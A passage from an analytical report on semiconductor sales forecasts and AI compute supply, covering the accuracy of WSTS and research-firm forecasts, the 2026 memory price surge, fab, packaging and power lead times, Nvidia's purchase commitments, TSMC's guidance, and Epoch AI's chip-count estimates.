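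| | Against the experts, 3 months | Against the experts, 2 months | Against the recalculations, 3 months | Against the recalculations, 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1.33 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.17 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 1.09 | 0.61 | 1.01 | 0.61 |

The experts beat every model at three months but lost to most of them at two months, as their average rank among the ten forecasts fell from about 3 to about 7. Simple statistical methods that continue a trend and a seasonal pattern did about as well as more elaborate ones. The experts had no particular advantage in categories with a short sales history, where Steinmeister and Pauly had expected judgment to help most.

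The two-month test was somewhat unfair to the experts, because the models used a month of industry data that the experts didn't have. The experts meet in the middle of the quarter and probably know their own companies' sales for the first month, but WSTS releases the industry's figure for that month only when it releases the forecast. The result shows that someone reading the forecast on the day it comes out can improve on it with a simple model and the extra month of data, but not that the models would have beaten the experts with the same information.

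The study covers only the current quarter, though. Companies that plan factories or data centers need forecasts at least a year ahead, which are much harder to make.

### One year ahead, and the sales cycle

The table shows the forecast that WSTS published each autumn for the following year, in billions of dollars. The naive baseline assumes that sales will grow at the same rate WSTS expected for the year in which it made the forecast. The 2026 sales figure is WSTS's estimate from 1 December 2026, which includes three quarters of actual sales.

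| Year | WSTS forecast | Naive baseline | Sales | Sales ÷ forecast | Sales ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 490 | 554 | 412 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 2020 | 433 | 357 | 440 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| 2021 | 469 | 455 | 556 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| 2022 | 601 | 695 | 574 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 2023 | 557 | 606 | 527 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 588 | 471 | 631 | 1.07 | 1.34 |
| 2025 | 697 | 746 | 796 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
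| 2026 | 975 | 946 | 1,803 | 1.85 | 1.91 |

Up to 2025, the experts' forecasts missed by about 10% on average, against about 20% for the baseline, and were too high about as often as too low. The baseline was more accurate only in 2025. It does badly in this industry because a bad year often follows a good one.

The swings come mostly from memory chips. Standard memory chips are much the same whoever makes them, so their price depends on how scarce they are. When they run short, prices jump, customers order more than they need, and makers start building new factories. The new capacity arrives a couple of years later, often when customers are using up the extra chips they bought, and prices collapse. In 2019 memory sales fell by about a third, while sales of all other chips fell by about 2%. In 2023 memory sales fell by more than a quarter, and sales of other chips again fell by about 2%.

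WSTS initially missed the downturns of 2019 and 2023. In autumn 2018 it expected slight growth in 2019, but sales fell 12%. In June 2022 it forecast $680 billion for 2023, 29% more than the industry sold. By November it had cut the forecast to $557 billion, closer to actual sales than the $596 billion Gartner forecast the same week.

### The forecasts for 2025, 2026 and 2027

The next table follows WSTS's forecasts for three years through each revision, again in billions of dollars. The August figures are recalculations.

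| Published | For 2025 | For 2026 | For 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 697 | – | – |
| June 2025 | 700.9 | 761 | – |
| August 2025 | about 728 | about 800 | – |
| December 2025 | 772 | 975 | – |
| June 2026 | 795.6 (actual) | 1,511 | 1,914 |
| August 2026 | – | 1,655 | about 2,100 |
| December 2026 | – | 1,803 | 2,599 |

Every revision was upward. The December 2025 figure for 2025 was only 3% too low, but the experts already had actual sales for the first three quarters. The whole $23 billion miss therefore fell in the fourth quarter, which they underestimated by roughly a tenth. That was an early sign of the larger miss for 2026, but correcting the 2025 figure would have raised the 2026 forecast by only 3%. Nearly all of the 2026 miss came from expecting sales to grow 26% when they more than doubled.

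The research firms did no better. Each firm counts sales differently, so their totals for 2025 range from $796 billion (WSTS) to $809 billion (Gartner, 2026) and about $830 billion (Omdia). The table therefore compares growth rates instead of dollar figures. A 1 in the last column would mean that the forecast matched the 127% growth WSTS now expects for 2026.

| Published | Forecaster | Growth in 2026 | Outcome ratio |
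|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | WSTS | 26% | 1.79 |
| February 2026 | TechInsights | 26% | 1.80 |
| April 2026 | Gartner | about 60% | about 1.4 |
| April 2026 | Omdia | 63% | 1.39 |
| 2 June 2026 | WSTS | 90% | 1.19 |
| 30 July 2026 | Omdia | 94% | 1.17 |
| 6 August 2026 | WSTS (recalculation) | 108% | 1.09 |
| 24 August 2026 | Gartner | 92% | 1.18 |

The TechInsights forecast is from its *McClean Report February 2026* (2026). Gartner's April figure is from Network World's *AI is turning the semiconductor market into a $1.6 trillion industry* (2026). Omdia's two forecasts are from Evertiq's *Omdia lifts 2026 semiconductor outlook as AI-driven memory constraints intensify* and Omdia's *AI Demand Drives 94.1% Surge in Semiconductor Forecast for 2026* (2026).

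The best of these was the August recalculation, which added no judgment about the rest of the year to what the experts had agreed in May. Gartner published a lower figure eighteen days later. By then WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) had reported first-half sales of $702 billion, up 102%, and Future Horizons (2026), an industry analyst, had noted that June's sales were up 136% from a year earlier. Gartner's total of $1,555 billion left about $425 billion for each of the two remaining quarters, if its count of the first half was close to WSTS's. Omdia's *Global Semiconductor Revenue Surges 31% to Record $425bn in 2Q26* (2026) reported the same amount for the second quarter, so Gartner was in effect forecasting that quarterly sales would stop growing.

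Omdia's July forecast of about $1.6 trillion for the full year was also out of date within weeks. In mid-September, Omdia expected sales of more than $1.25 trillion in the first three quarters, so the July forecast could come true only if sales fell about 25% from the third quarter to the fourth.

WSTS also played down the change in August, when it described its spring forecast as largely confirmed even though the recalculated total for 2026 was almost 10% higher after only two months. The recalculation kept the growth rates from May, which were also too low. It implied second-half sales of about $950 billion, but WSTS now expects about $1,100 billion.

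### How much of the 2026 miss was price

WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) and the December 2026 release, which Libnanews (2026) summarizes, both give separate figures for memory, so the forecast error can be split between memory and the rest of the market. The figures are for 2026, in billions of dollars.

| | Forecast of December 2025 | Estimate of December 2026 | Difference | Outcome ratio |
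|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 295 | 1,023 | 728 | 3.47 |
| Logic (including AI processors) | 391 | 464 | 74 | 1.19 |
| All other chips | 290 | 315 | 26 | 1.09 |
| Total | 975 | 1,803 | 828 | 1.85 |

Memory accounts for 88% of the miss. Without it, the forecast would have been about 15% too low, no worse than in 2021. Other forecasters were also fairly close on non-memory chips. IDC (2026), another research firm, forecast 2026 non-memory sales of $694 billion in April, and Gartner forecast $718 billion in August, while WSTS's latest figure is $780 billion. The firms disagreed widely on memory. In April, Omdia expected sales of working memory (DRAM) to nearly double in 2026, and IDC expected them to nearly triple. Gartner expected a rise of 125% in April and 247% in August.

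WSTS attributes the rise in memory sales to AI demand for fast, high-capacity memory and to a steep increase in average selling prices. It publishes no forecast of the number of chips, so the size of the price effect has to be estimated from other evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that the industry's shipments, measured in bits, are expected to grow by a percentage in the low 20s for DRAM and the mid-20s for NAND, the flash memory used for storage. If shipments grew by about 23% in 2026, memory sales at 2025 prices would have been about $283 billion. Actual sales of $1,023 billion would then mean that the average price per bit rose to about 3.6 times its 2025 level.

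This estimate is rough because the shipment figures may not apply to 2026 itself, and part of the higher average price reflects a shift toward high-bandwidth memory, which costs more per bit. But the conclusion would hold even if shipments had grown by 50%, twice the expected rate, because the average price would still have tripled.

By this reckoning, the experts' $295 billion was a good forecast of how much memory the industry would ship, valued at close to 2025 prices, but they got the price wrong. Chipmakers' purchases of silicon also grew slowly. SEMI (2026), the trade body for equipment and materials suppliers, reported that shipments of silicon wafers rose 7.4% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. That figure covers all kinds of chip, and makers fit more bits on each wafer over time, so it understates growth in memory output. Even so, physical production cannot have come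 close to doubling.

Prices rose this far because makers could not expand output quickly and were moving capacity to high-bandwidth memory. Omdia said this memory sells in lower volumes at much higher prices, which leaves less capacity for ordinary memory. Phone and computer makers then had to pay more or buy less. Omdia expected chip revenue from phones to grow in 2026 while phone shipments stayed roughly flat. In April, Gartner's Rajeev Rajput said that high memory prices would destroy or delay demand outside AI into 2028. By the autumn, Micron was shipping less memory for personal computers and phones than before but earning a margin of 88% on it.

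Most of the extra $828 billion paid for roughly the same chips at higher prices, so treating it as extra computing power would greatly overstate supply. The higher prices also reduce how much cloud companies can buy with their budgets, although long-term contracts, such as Nvidia's with memory makers, delay part of this effect.

Sales of logic chips are a better guide, and the latest revision to their forecast matters more. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026), the June release, forecast $523 billion of logic sales for 2027, and the December release forecasts $691 billion, 32% more. Logic makes up about a quarter of the increase in the 2027 total. The new forecast implies that logic sales will grow by 49%, which fits with Nvidia expecting its revenue to grow by about 75%.

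### One trillion dollars by 2030

Until 2025 the industry's favorite long-range forecast was that annual sales would reach $1 trillion in 2030. McKinsey made this forecast in April 2022, assuming that sales would grow by 6 to 8% a year, with prices rising by about 2% a year. The forecast looked too high for three years, as sales grew by only 4% a year from 2021 to 2024 by WSTS's count. Growth of 26% in 2025 put sales back above McKinsey's path, and sales for 2026 passed $1 trillion in the third quarter, four years early.

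Forecasters then raised their forecasts for 2030, which soon looked too low again. In July 2026 Huang (2026), in *AI supercycle could drive semiconductor market beyond US$2 trillion by 2030*, forecast sales above $2 trillion by 2030, although WSTS was already forecasting $1.9 trillion for 2027. In December WSTS raised its 2027 forecast to $2.6 trillion. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 noted in *WSTS 估明年全球半導體產值將突破2.5兆美元 提早達到2030目標* (2026) that sales would then reach the levels major institutions had forecast for 2030 three years early.

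The 2022 forecast missed for much the same reason as the WSTS forecast for 2026. If prices had risen 2% a year, the industry would probably not have sold $1 trillion of chips in 2026. Returning memory sales to about $283 billion and leaving other sales unchanged would bring the total to just under $1.1 trillion, but higher prices also caused some of the rise in sales of other chips.

The 2027 forecast depends on memory prices staying high. WSTS expects memory sales to rise by another 50%, to $1.5 trillion, which would be 59% of all chip sales. Gartner expected supply to stay tight in 2027 despite new capacity, and did not expect prices to ease much until late that year. Nikkei's report on the new forecast, relayed in 聯合新聞網's *全球半導體市場規模 明年衝2.59兆美元！WSTS大幅上修預測* (2026), named two risks: stricter rules on data centers after the Democrats' gains in the American midterm elections, and trouble among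 Nvidia's customers in raising money. A fall in memory prices is a third risk, since that is how the industry's last two downturns began. If memory shipments grew by 25% in 2027 and the average price fell to half its 2026 level, which would still be well above 2025's, memory sales would be about $640 billion. Even with record chip shipments, total sales would then be about $1.7 trillion, two thirds of the forecast.

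## How far ahead fab, packaging, memory and power commitments fix supply

Memory prices rose several-fold in 2026 because makers could not add much output within a year. Each of the other steps between a silicon wafer and a running data center has its own delay. These delays determine how much of next year's supply companies can still change.

### How long each step takes

In January 2026 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build. He expected TSMC's 2026 spending to add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. TSMC's first fab in Japan took from April 2022 to December 2024, and its first in Arizona took from spring 2021 to late 2024.

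Equipping an existing building is quicker than constructing a new one. Chipmakers typically wait 12 to 18 months for an EUV machine and then need some months to install it. In September 2023, TSMC's then chairman Mark Liu estimated that expanding packaging capacity enough to relieve a shortage would take about 18 months.

A memory fab takes at least as long to build as a logic fab. Micron broke ground in Idaho in September 2022, and in December 2025 it expected the first wafers in mid-2027, though the 2023 memory slump came in between. SK Hynix was faster at Cheongju, South Korea, where it resumed work on a paused building in April 2024 and opened the clean room about eighteen months later.

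Manufacturing adds months of delay even when every factory is ready. TrendForce reported in 2024 that high-bandwidth memory takes more than two quarters from the first wafer step to the finished stack. Outside analysts estimated that an H100 takes about six months to make. Nvidia warns in its annual reports that its manufacturing lead times can exceed twelve months.

Data centers take about as long as fabs. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee payments on 4.25 gigawatts of OpenAI data centers in Ohio. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives fiscal 2029 as the expected date for the first of them, 1.5 to 2.5 years after the agreement.

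Power can take even longer. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. The Virginia utility Dominion Energy told developers in 2024 that the largest new data centers might wait up to seven years for a connection. Many developers therefore plan to generate their own electricity, but GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, said in December 2025 that its backlog stretched into 2029.

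Developers can sometimes avoid the wait. In 2024 xAI put its first 100,000 GPUs into service in Memphis in about four months by using an empty factory and mobile gas turbines. Few sites offer that combination, so this approach adds little to total supply.

Subtracting these lead times from a target date gives the date by which companies had to act. The table lists these dates for accelerators due to be running by December 2027, allowing a few months to build and install servers.

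| Step | Usual lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection that needs new lines | 4–8 years | 2023 |
| Large gas turbine | 3 years or more | 2024 |
| New fab | 2–3 years | spring 2025 |
| Data center | 2–3 years | late 2025 |
| EUV machine for an existing fab | 1–1.5 years, plus installation | autumn 2025 |
| Packaging line | about 1.5 years | early 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory wafers | over 6 months | early 2027 |
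| Processor wafers | about 6 months | spring 2027 |

### One, two and four years ahead

By December 2026, companies could affect accelerator supply at the end of 2027 mainly by deciding which wafers to start. Even so, the output of a fixed set of factories can vary. In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue would grow by close to 30% that year, and by October it expected 44%. That is about 11% more revenue than it first forecast, although it could hardly have added a factory in the meantime. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices and a shift toward more expensive products, so physical output probably varied by less than 11%.

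The split of chip supply between products can change much more than the total. At an investor conference in July, TSMC said it was dividing limited capacity among CPUs, GPUs and custom AI chips, as 魏 (2026) reported for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025. Moving wafers from phones to accelerators could therefore raise AI supply quickly if packaging and memory kept up. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year when TSMC's grew by 44%.

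Two years ahead, fab buildings are mostly fixed, but chipmakers can still order machines for them, add packaging lines and convert older production. Equipment sales reflect how much of this they are doing. In July, SEMI (2026) forecast that chipmaking equipment sales would reach $166 billion in 2026, about 14% more than the $145 billion it had forecast seven months earlier. It expected sales of equipment for making DRAM to rise 39% in 2026 and 27% in 2027. Inflation accounts for part of the increase, but most of those machines will add to output in 2027 and 2028.

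Almost nothing about chip production is fixed four years ahead. TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans in July, enough for about four more fabs, but said their timing would depend on the market and customers. A forecast of chip output in 2030 is therefore largely a forecast of what buyers will want and can pay for. Power is less flexible, because developers who want a large turbine or a new transmission line in 2030 have to commit by about 2026 or 2027.

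### Nvidia's purchase commitments

Since July 2026 Nvidia has reported both the total of its purchase commitments and when they fall due. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars. The 2025 figure comes from Boardroom Alpha, the January figure from Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* and the October 2026 figures from Tom's Hardware. The last column divides the total by Nvidia's cost of revenue in the quarter just ended, to show how many quarters of production the contracts would cover at the current rate.

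| End of quarter | Total | Due in rest of fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Fiscal 2029 | Later | Quarters covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50 | – | – | – | – | 3.3 |
| January 2026 | 95 | – | – | – | – | 5.6 |
| April 2026 | 119 | – | – | – | – | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | 279 | 92 | 87 | 88 | 12 | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | 390 | 69 | 203 | 92 | 26 | 13.4 |

Nvidia attributed the jumps in its supply commitments in July and October mainly to memory. Between those dates, commitments for fiscal 2028 rose by $116 billion, more than the $111 billion net increase in total commitments. In August, when its commitments for fiscal 2028 came to $87 billion, Nvidia forecast 70% revenue growth for that year. Producing that much revenue would cost about $190 billion at the profit margin it expected. Kress told analysts on the August call that supply commitments gave the company confidence in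 its forecast, but they covered less than half of that cost. Nvidia either had been promised capacity it had not yet signed for or was confident that it could get it.

By November the value of the contracts for fiscal 2028 had risen to match the cost of meeting Nvidia's raised forecast. The match is partly a coincidence, because parts that arrive in one year often go into products sold in the next.

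A fairer test covers all five quarters to January 2028. Contracts worth $272 billion fall due in that period, and meeting Nvidia's forecasts would cost about $241 billion. The remaining $31 billion could go into inventory, which a growing company has to build up. In the first half of fiscal 2027, the increase in Nvidia's inventory equalled 23% of its costs, and the same rate over the five quarters would require about $55 billion for inventory. On that basis, the contracts cover about nine tenths of what Nvidia needs, and it has time to order the rest.

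The contracts make Nvidia's revenue forecast plausible, but they are a much weaker guide to how many chips it will produce, because higher memory prices have raised the dollar value of the same order.

The contracts also don't add their full value to the world's supply. When Nvidia reserves memory from a sold-out factory, Google, AMD or a phone maker can't buy it. Total supply rises only where Nvidia's money leads a supplier to expand. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) describes some cases, including an agreement worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, billions more for packaging at SPIL in Taiwan, and a more than 3.5-fold increase in the capacity that Kinsus sets aside for Nvidia's substrates, the boards that connect a chip to its circuit board. Kress also said Nvidia might prepay suppliers to speed up expansion.

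Another limit is the space and power that customers have for the chips. Nvidia can earn about $25 billion per gigawatt of data center with Blackwell and about $40 billion with Vera Rubin, according to the transcript of the August call (NVIDIA). At those rates, the data-center share of Nvidia's fiscal 2028 revenue forecast implies about 17 gigawatts if every system is Vera Rubin, or about 20 if a quarter of that revenue comes from Blackwell. The same arithmetic gives about 15 gigawatts for fiscal 2027, so revenue could grow by 75% with only 15 to 30% more new power than in fiscal 2027. The gigawatt estimates are minimums because the revenue per gigawatt assumes that the customer buys Nvidia's full range of processors and networking.

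Even that increase may be hard to find. On the same call, Kress expected neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out GPUs, to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. The Ohio campus will not help until fiscal 2029. Nvidia now plans to focus its support for customers on land, power and buildings, and its guarantees had reached $118 billion by October, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026). When an analyst asked Huang in August to rank the bottlenecks, he declined and said "our entire supply chain is challenged", SiliconANGLE reported.

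### TSMC's forecasts and spending

TSMC has good reason to forecast carefully because it hears from nearly every AI chip designer and loses money on idle fabs. It reports AI revenue only as a rough share of total revenue, which works out to about $4 billion in 2023, $13 billion in 2024 and $22 billion in 2025. Its definition of AI revenue changed slightly over this period, so the outcome ratios in the table are approximate.

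| Made | TSMC's forecast for AI chips | Implied revenue | Outcome | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | nearly 50% growth a year for five years | $9 billion in 2025 | $22 billion | 2.3 |
| April 2024 | more than double in 2024 | over $8 billion in 2024 | $13 billion | up to 1.5 |
| January 2025 | double in 2025 | $26 billion in 2025 | $22 billion | 0.85 |
| January 2025 | mid-40s % a year, 2024 to 2029 | $19 billion in 2025 | $22 billion | 1.2 |
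| January 2026 | mid-to-high 50s % a year, 2024 to 2029 | about $125 billion in 2029 | – | – |

TSMC's forecast that its AI revenue would double in 2025 was one of the few forecasts in the AI boom that were too high. American export rules stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China that April, which probably caused part of the shortfall. TSMC's longer-term forecasts were too low, and in January 2026 it raised them enough to imply about 50% more AI revenue in 2029 than before.

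TSMC has also been cautious in forecasting its total revenue, and it raised its 2026 growth forecast in both July and October. Its third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, against guidance of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion, according to Market Business News. That is 1.03 times the midpoint of the guidance, an outcome ratio close to Nvidia's.

The capital spending plan is more informative about later years. TSMC planned to spend $52 to 56 billion in 2026 and raised this to $60 to 64 billion in July. Stronger demand and higher equipment and building costs both contributed to the increase, so capacity will rise by less than the 15% increase in planned spending. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC left the plan unchanged in October and expected to spend more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years.

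TSMC may not spend the full amount this year. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so it would need to spend $19 to 23 billion in the last quarter, compared with $13.8 billion in the third. It spent 14% less than the midpoint of its first plan for 2022 and 11% less in 2023. In October 2022 it attributed half of that year's cut to late tool deliveries. In 2024 and 2025 it came within 2% of the midpoint.

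Because Wei expects this money to produce chips mainly in 2028 and 2029, TSMC has to judge whether customers will still want them then. He told investors in January that he was "very nervous" about it and had spent months questioning cloud companies. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their business. When he asked about electricity, they said they had begun planning for it years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck.

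By October TSMC had sent teams to the United States to look at data-center construction and power supply, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). Wei said that the feedback was good, that the cloud companies were ready, and that TSMC would expand at full speed. He listed an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, due to begin volume production in the first half of 2028.

These checks are better evidence than a customer's order, because a customer who fears a shortage has reason to order more than it needs. But a site visit can confirm only that a building will be ready in the next year or two, not whether its owner will have the money to fill it with new chips in 2029.

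### Past shortages, delays and excess orders

The 2023 packaging shortage was a test of forecasting supply from lead times. In July 2023 Wei said that TSMC could make enough AI processors but not package them all. He planned to roughly double CoWoS capacity and expected the shortage to ease toward the end of 2024. TSMC more than doubled its capacity in 2024 and said it would do so again in 2025, but the shortage continued. In July 2026 TSMC still described packaging capacity as very tight, and it welcomed Intel's rival packaging method because customers could use it to package chips made by TSMC.

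TSMC had forecast its own supply correctly or slightly too low, but had been wrong about demand. Waiting times fell for a while before demand grew further. UBS analysts estimated in February 2024 that the wait for an H100 had dropped to three or four months, from eight to eleven in late 2023.

Outside forecasts of packaging capacity were too low at first. In June 2023 TrendForce expected TSMC to reach 12,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of that year, and advanced packaging capacity to grow by 30 to 40% in 2024, which implies about 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024. By April 2024 TrendForce expected close to 40,000, about two and a half times as many. It also expected capacity to nearly double again in 2025, which is consistent with later estimates of 75,000 to 80,000 wafers a month at the end of that year. TSMC doesn't publish its wafer capacity, so these figures are all estimates.

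Forecasts improved between June 2023 and April 2024, as lead times would suggest. In June 2023 TSMC had not yet placed most of its equipment orders. By the following spring it had, so an analyst who talked to equipment makers could learn about most of the capacity that would exist in late 2024.

Supply could expand this fast because only packaging was short. TSMC had spare capacity at its advanced fabs after the slump of 2022 and 2023, and it had opened a large packaging plant at Zhunan in June 2023, so it could add packaging lines without waiting for a new building. In late 2026, fabs, packaging, memory and power are all short. Adding packaging lines would therefore increase output much less than it did in 2024, and a forecast made now for late 2028 is probably more reliable than one made in 2023 for 2025 was.

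Although Nvidia had the capacity, Blackwell was delayed in 2024 because the product wasn't ready. In May 2024 Huang said that shipments would begin that quarter, increase in the next one and bring "a lot" of revenue that year. But the design had a flaw that reduced yield. Nvidia changed the mask, the template that prints the circuit onto the wafer, and in August moved the production ramp to the quarter ending in January 2025. In that quarter it sold $11 billion of Blackwell products, well above the "several billion" it had forecast after the delay.

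Blackwell's delay barely affected Nvidia's revenue, which still exceeded guidance in the October 2024 quarter because customers bought more Hopper chips instead. It reduced computing power more, since Blackwell provides more of it per dollar. A revenue forecast based on Nvidia's orders would have been right, but converting it into H100-equivalents using the planned product schedule would have overestimated computing power for a quarter or two.

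Data center delays reduce the computing power in use without changing chip sales. In November 2025, the neocloud CoreWeave cut its capital spending forecast for that year by about 40%, from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, because a developer was late with a data center. It cut its revenue forecast by only about 3%, since most of the missing capacity would have earned little before January.

Microsoft had a similar problem. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that month that the company might have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings. Late deliveries of capacity were still holding down its spending nearly a year later.

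Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two finished data centers in Santa Clara, California, with nearly 100 megawatts of capacity between them, stood empty because the city's utility could not yet supply them with power. One developer had applied to build in 2019, and the utility expected to complete its upgrade in 2028. A forecaster who counted completed buildings as supply would have included both.

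In the fourth case, Nvidia had bought too much. After the chip shortage of 2021 it signed long contracts, and in May 2022 it had about $9.6 billion of purchase commitments, equal to just over three fiscal quarters of production at the time. Then sales of gaming cards collapsed. Nvidia had forecast revenue of $8.1 billion for the quarter ending in July but made $6.7 billion. Over the fiscal year it recorded $2.2 billion in charges for excess inventory, about half of them for parts it had contracted to buy but not yet received.

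Those charges came to just under a quarter of the commitments. The same share of $390 billion would be nearly $90 billion, though this is only an illustration, because AI buyers may behave quite differently from people who buy gaming cards. But Nvidia's contracts now cover about thirteen quarters of production at the current rate, four times as many as in 2022, so its commitments extend much further into a period that nobody can forecast well.

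Nvidia's 2022 charges also show how quickly an accurate view of demand can become outdated. The company took another $0.7 billion in charges in the October quarter, largely because of weaker data-center demand in China. ChatGPT came out a month after that quarter ended, and by May 2023 Nvidia was buying far more supply.

### When commitments set a floor and when they set a ceiling

Purchase commitments set a minimum level of supply when suppliers already have the capacity to deliver and the buyer has to pay either way. Nvidia's inventory nearly doubled in fiscal 2023 even though its revenue was flat, because the parts it had ordered kept arriving. Those commitments set a minimum for the number of parts made, but not for sales or computing power in use. The minimum can also fail for a particular product, as it did for the H20 when the April 2025 export rule left Nvidia with parts it could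 not use.

Commitments limit supply when demand exceeds it, suppliers have sold everything they can make, and too little time remains to add capacity. Nvidia is now in that position for most of fiscal 2028, so its growth forecast for that year depends on what suppliers can deliver. The limit is somewhat flexible, as TSMC's extra 11% in 2026 suggests, and Nvidia has already raised its forecast once.

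Commitments for years further ahead may be only a fraction of eventual orders. In July 2026, six months before fiscal 2028 was due to begin, Nvidia's contracts for that year totaled $87 billion, less than half of what they became three months later. A forecast that treated the $87 billion as a ceiling would have been far too low. The $92 billion that Nvidia has committed for fiscal 2029 should likewise be read as an early part of its orders, not as a sign that it expects sales to halve.

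Data center capacity can instead limit how much computing power is in use. Forecasters can't tell from Nvidia's contracts whether utilities and data center builders will finish on time, and customers without powered sites for their chips will eventually stop buying them. A forecast for 2028 therefore needs a separate count of powered sites, and most developers who will have one by then have already started work on it.

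## Forecasts of total AI compute: supply-chain models and trend extrapolation

Contracts and lead times indicate roughly how many chips one company can sell next year. Forecasts of the total computing power of all AI accelerators, whether from supply-chain models or trend extrapolation, start from a count of the chips already sold. Public counts were incomplete until January 2026, when Epoch AI released one totaling more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

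### How Epoch AI counts chips

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales by splitting each quarter's revenue among chip models, then dividing each model's share by its estimated price. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025, worth $23 billion at $43,000 each.

Estimating Google's TPU production takes more steps. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Around 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for $12 billion. You et al. estimate the price of each TPU version by adding Broadcom's margin to the estimated cost of making it. For example, a version that costs about $1,700 to make sells for about $4,100.

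For Amazon, they start from two large campuses with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips and assume that the campuses hold roughly half of all Trainium2 chips sold. For Huawei, they combine other analysts' estimates.

They then run the calculation many times with prices and product shares drawn from plausible ranges to get a 90% interval for each chip. Most of these intervals run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The interval for the B300 in that quarter is narrower, 461,000 to 638,000, while the newest TPU's runs from 24,000 to 78,000. The Trainium estimates have no interval. Errors partly cancel when analysts add up many chips, but not if the same mistake, such as a price that is too high, affects all of Nvidia's products.

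By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, including any that owners had retired. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million of them were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

### Growth in sales and growth in the total

Growth rates for "AI compute" can refer to the computing power sold in a period (the flow) or to all the computing power sold so far (the stock). The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents.

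| Year | Sold during the year | Total sold since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | about 14 | 20–21 |

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that global computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI fitted this trend to quarterly sales, so the figure is the growth rate of capacity added each quarter rather than of the total stock as the wording suggests. In October 2026, it estimated that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

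The two estimates differ mainly because only the first includes 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold as Nvidia's H100 arrived and demand rose after ChatGPT. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

If sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, and when sales growth slows, stock growth slows later. In 2025 sales grew 2.7-fold and the stock tripled. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the past year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. If that refers to the stock, chipmakers had sold about 43 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Extrapolating from the quarterly sales of late 2025 at the October rate gives nearly the same total.

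### One year's forecast by each method

A trend extrapolation needs a starting value, a growth rate and a length of time:

C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ

A forecast of 2025 sales made at the end of 2024 starts from C₀ = 5.3 million H100-equivalents, the number sold in 2024. The growth rate from the table is 4.1, but the table's 2023 figure covers only Nvidia and Google. Those two companies' sales grew 3.1-fold, which gives a forecast of 16.7 million. Actual sales were about 14 million, or 0.86 times the forecast.

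A supply-chain model multiplies the number of wafers by the good chips on each wafer and by the performance of each chip. Shortages elsewhere can hold the number of chips below what the wafers would allow, so the model takes the smallest of four limits:

C = performance per chip × the smallest of:
- logic wafers × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per chip
- packaging wafers × chips per packaging wafer
- gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory ÷ gigabytes per chip
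- gigawatts of new data center power ÷ power per chip

Suppose that every AI chip sold in 2025 had been a Blackwell, which has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

Each Blackwell chip has two large logic dies. If a wafer yields about 40 good dies, 10 million chips need half a million wafers. Accelerators used only a small share of advanced dies in 2025, so logic die supply was far from limiting their production.

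**Packaging.** In 2024, TrendForce forecast that TSMC's packaging capacity would nearly double during 2025 from about 40,000 wafers a month. That averages about 57,500 wafers a month, or 690,000 for the year. If AI chips get 90% of them and each wafer holds 16 Blackwells, a common assumption among analysts, packaging limits the year's supply to 9.9 million chips.

Micron estimated the 2025 market for high-bandwidth memory at $35 billion, which would buy 2.3 billion gigabytes at $15 a gigabyte. That is enough for at most 9.7 million chips with 240 gigabytes each, the average of the two main Blackwell versions. At prices of $10 to $20 a gigabyte, the limit would be between 7 and 15 million chips.

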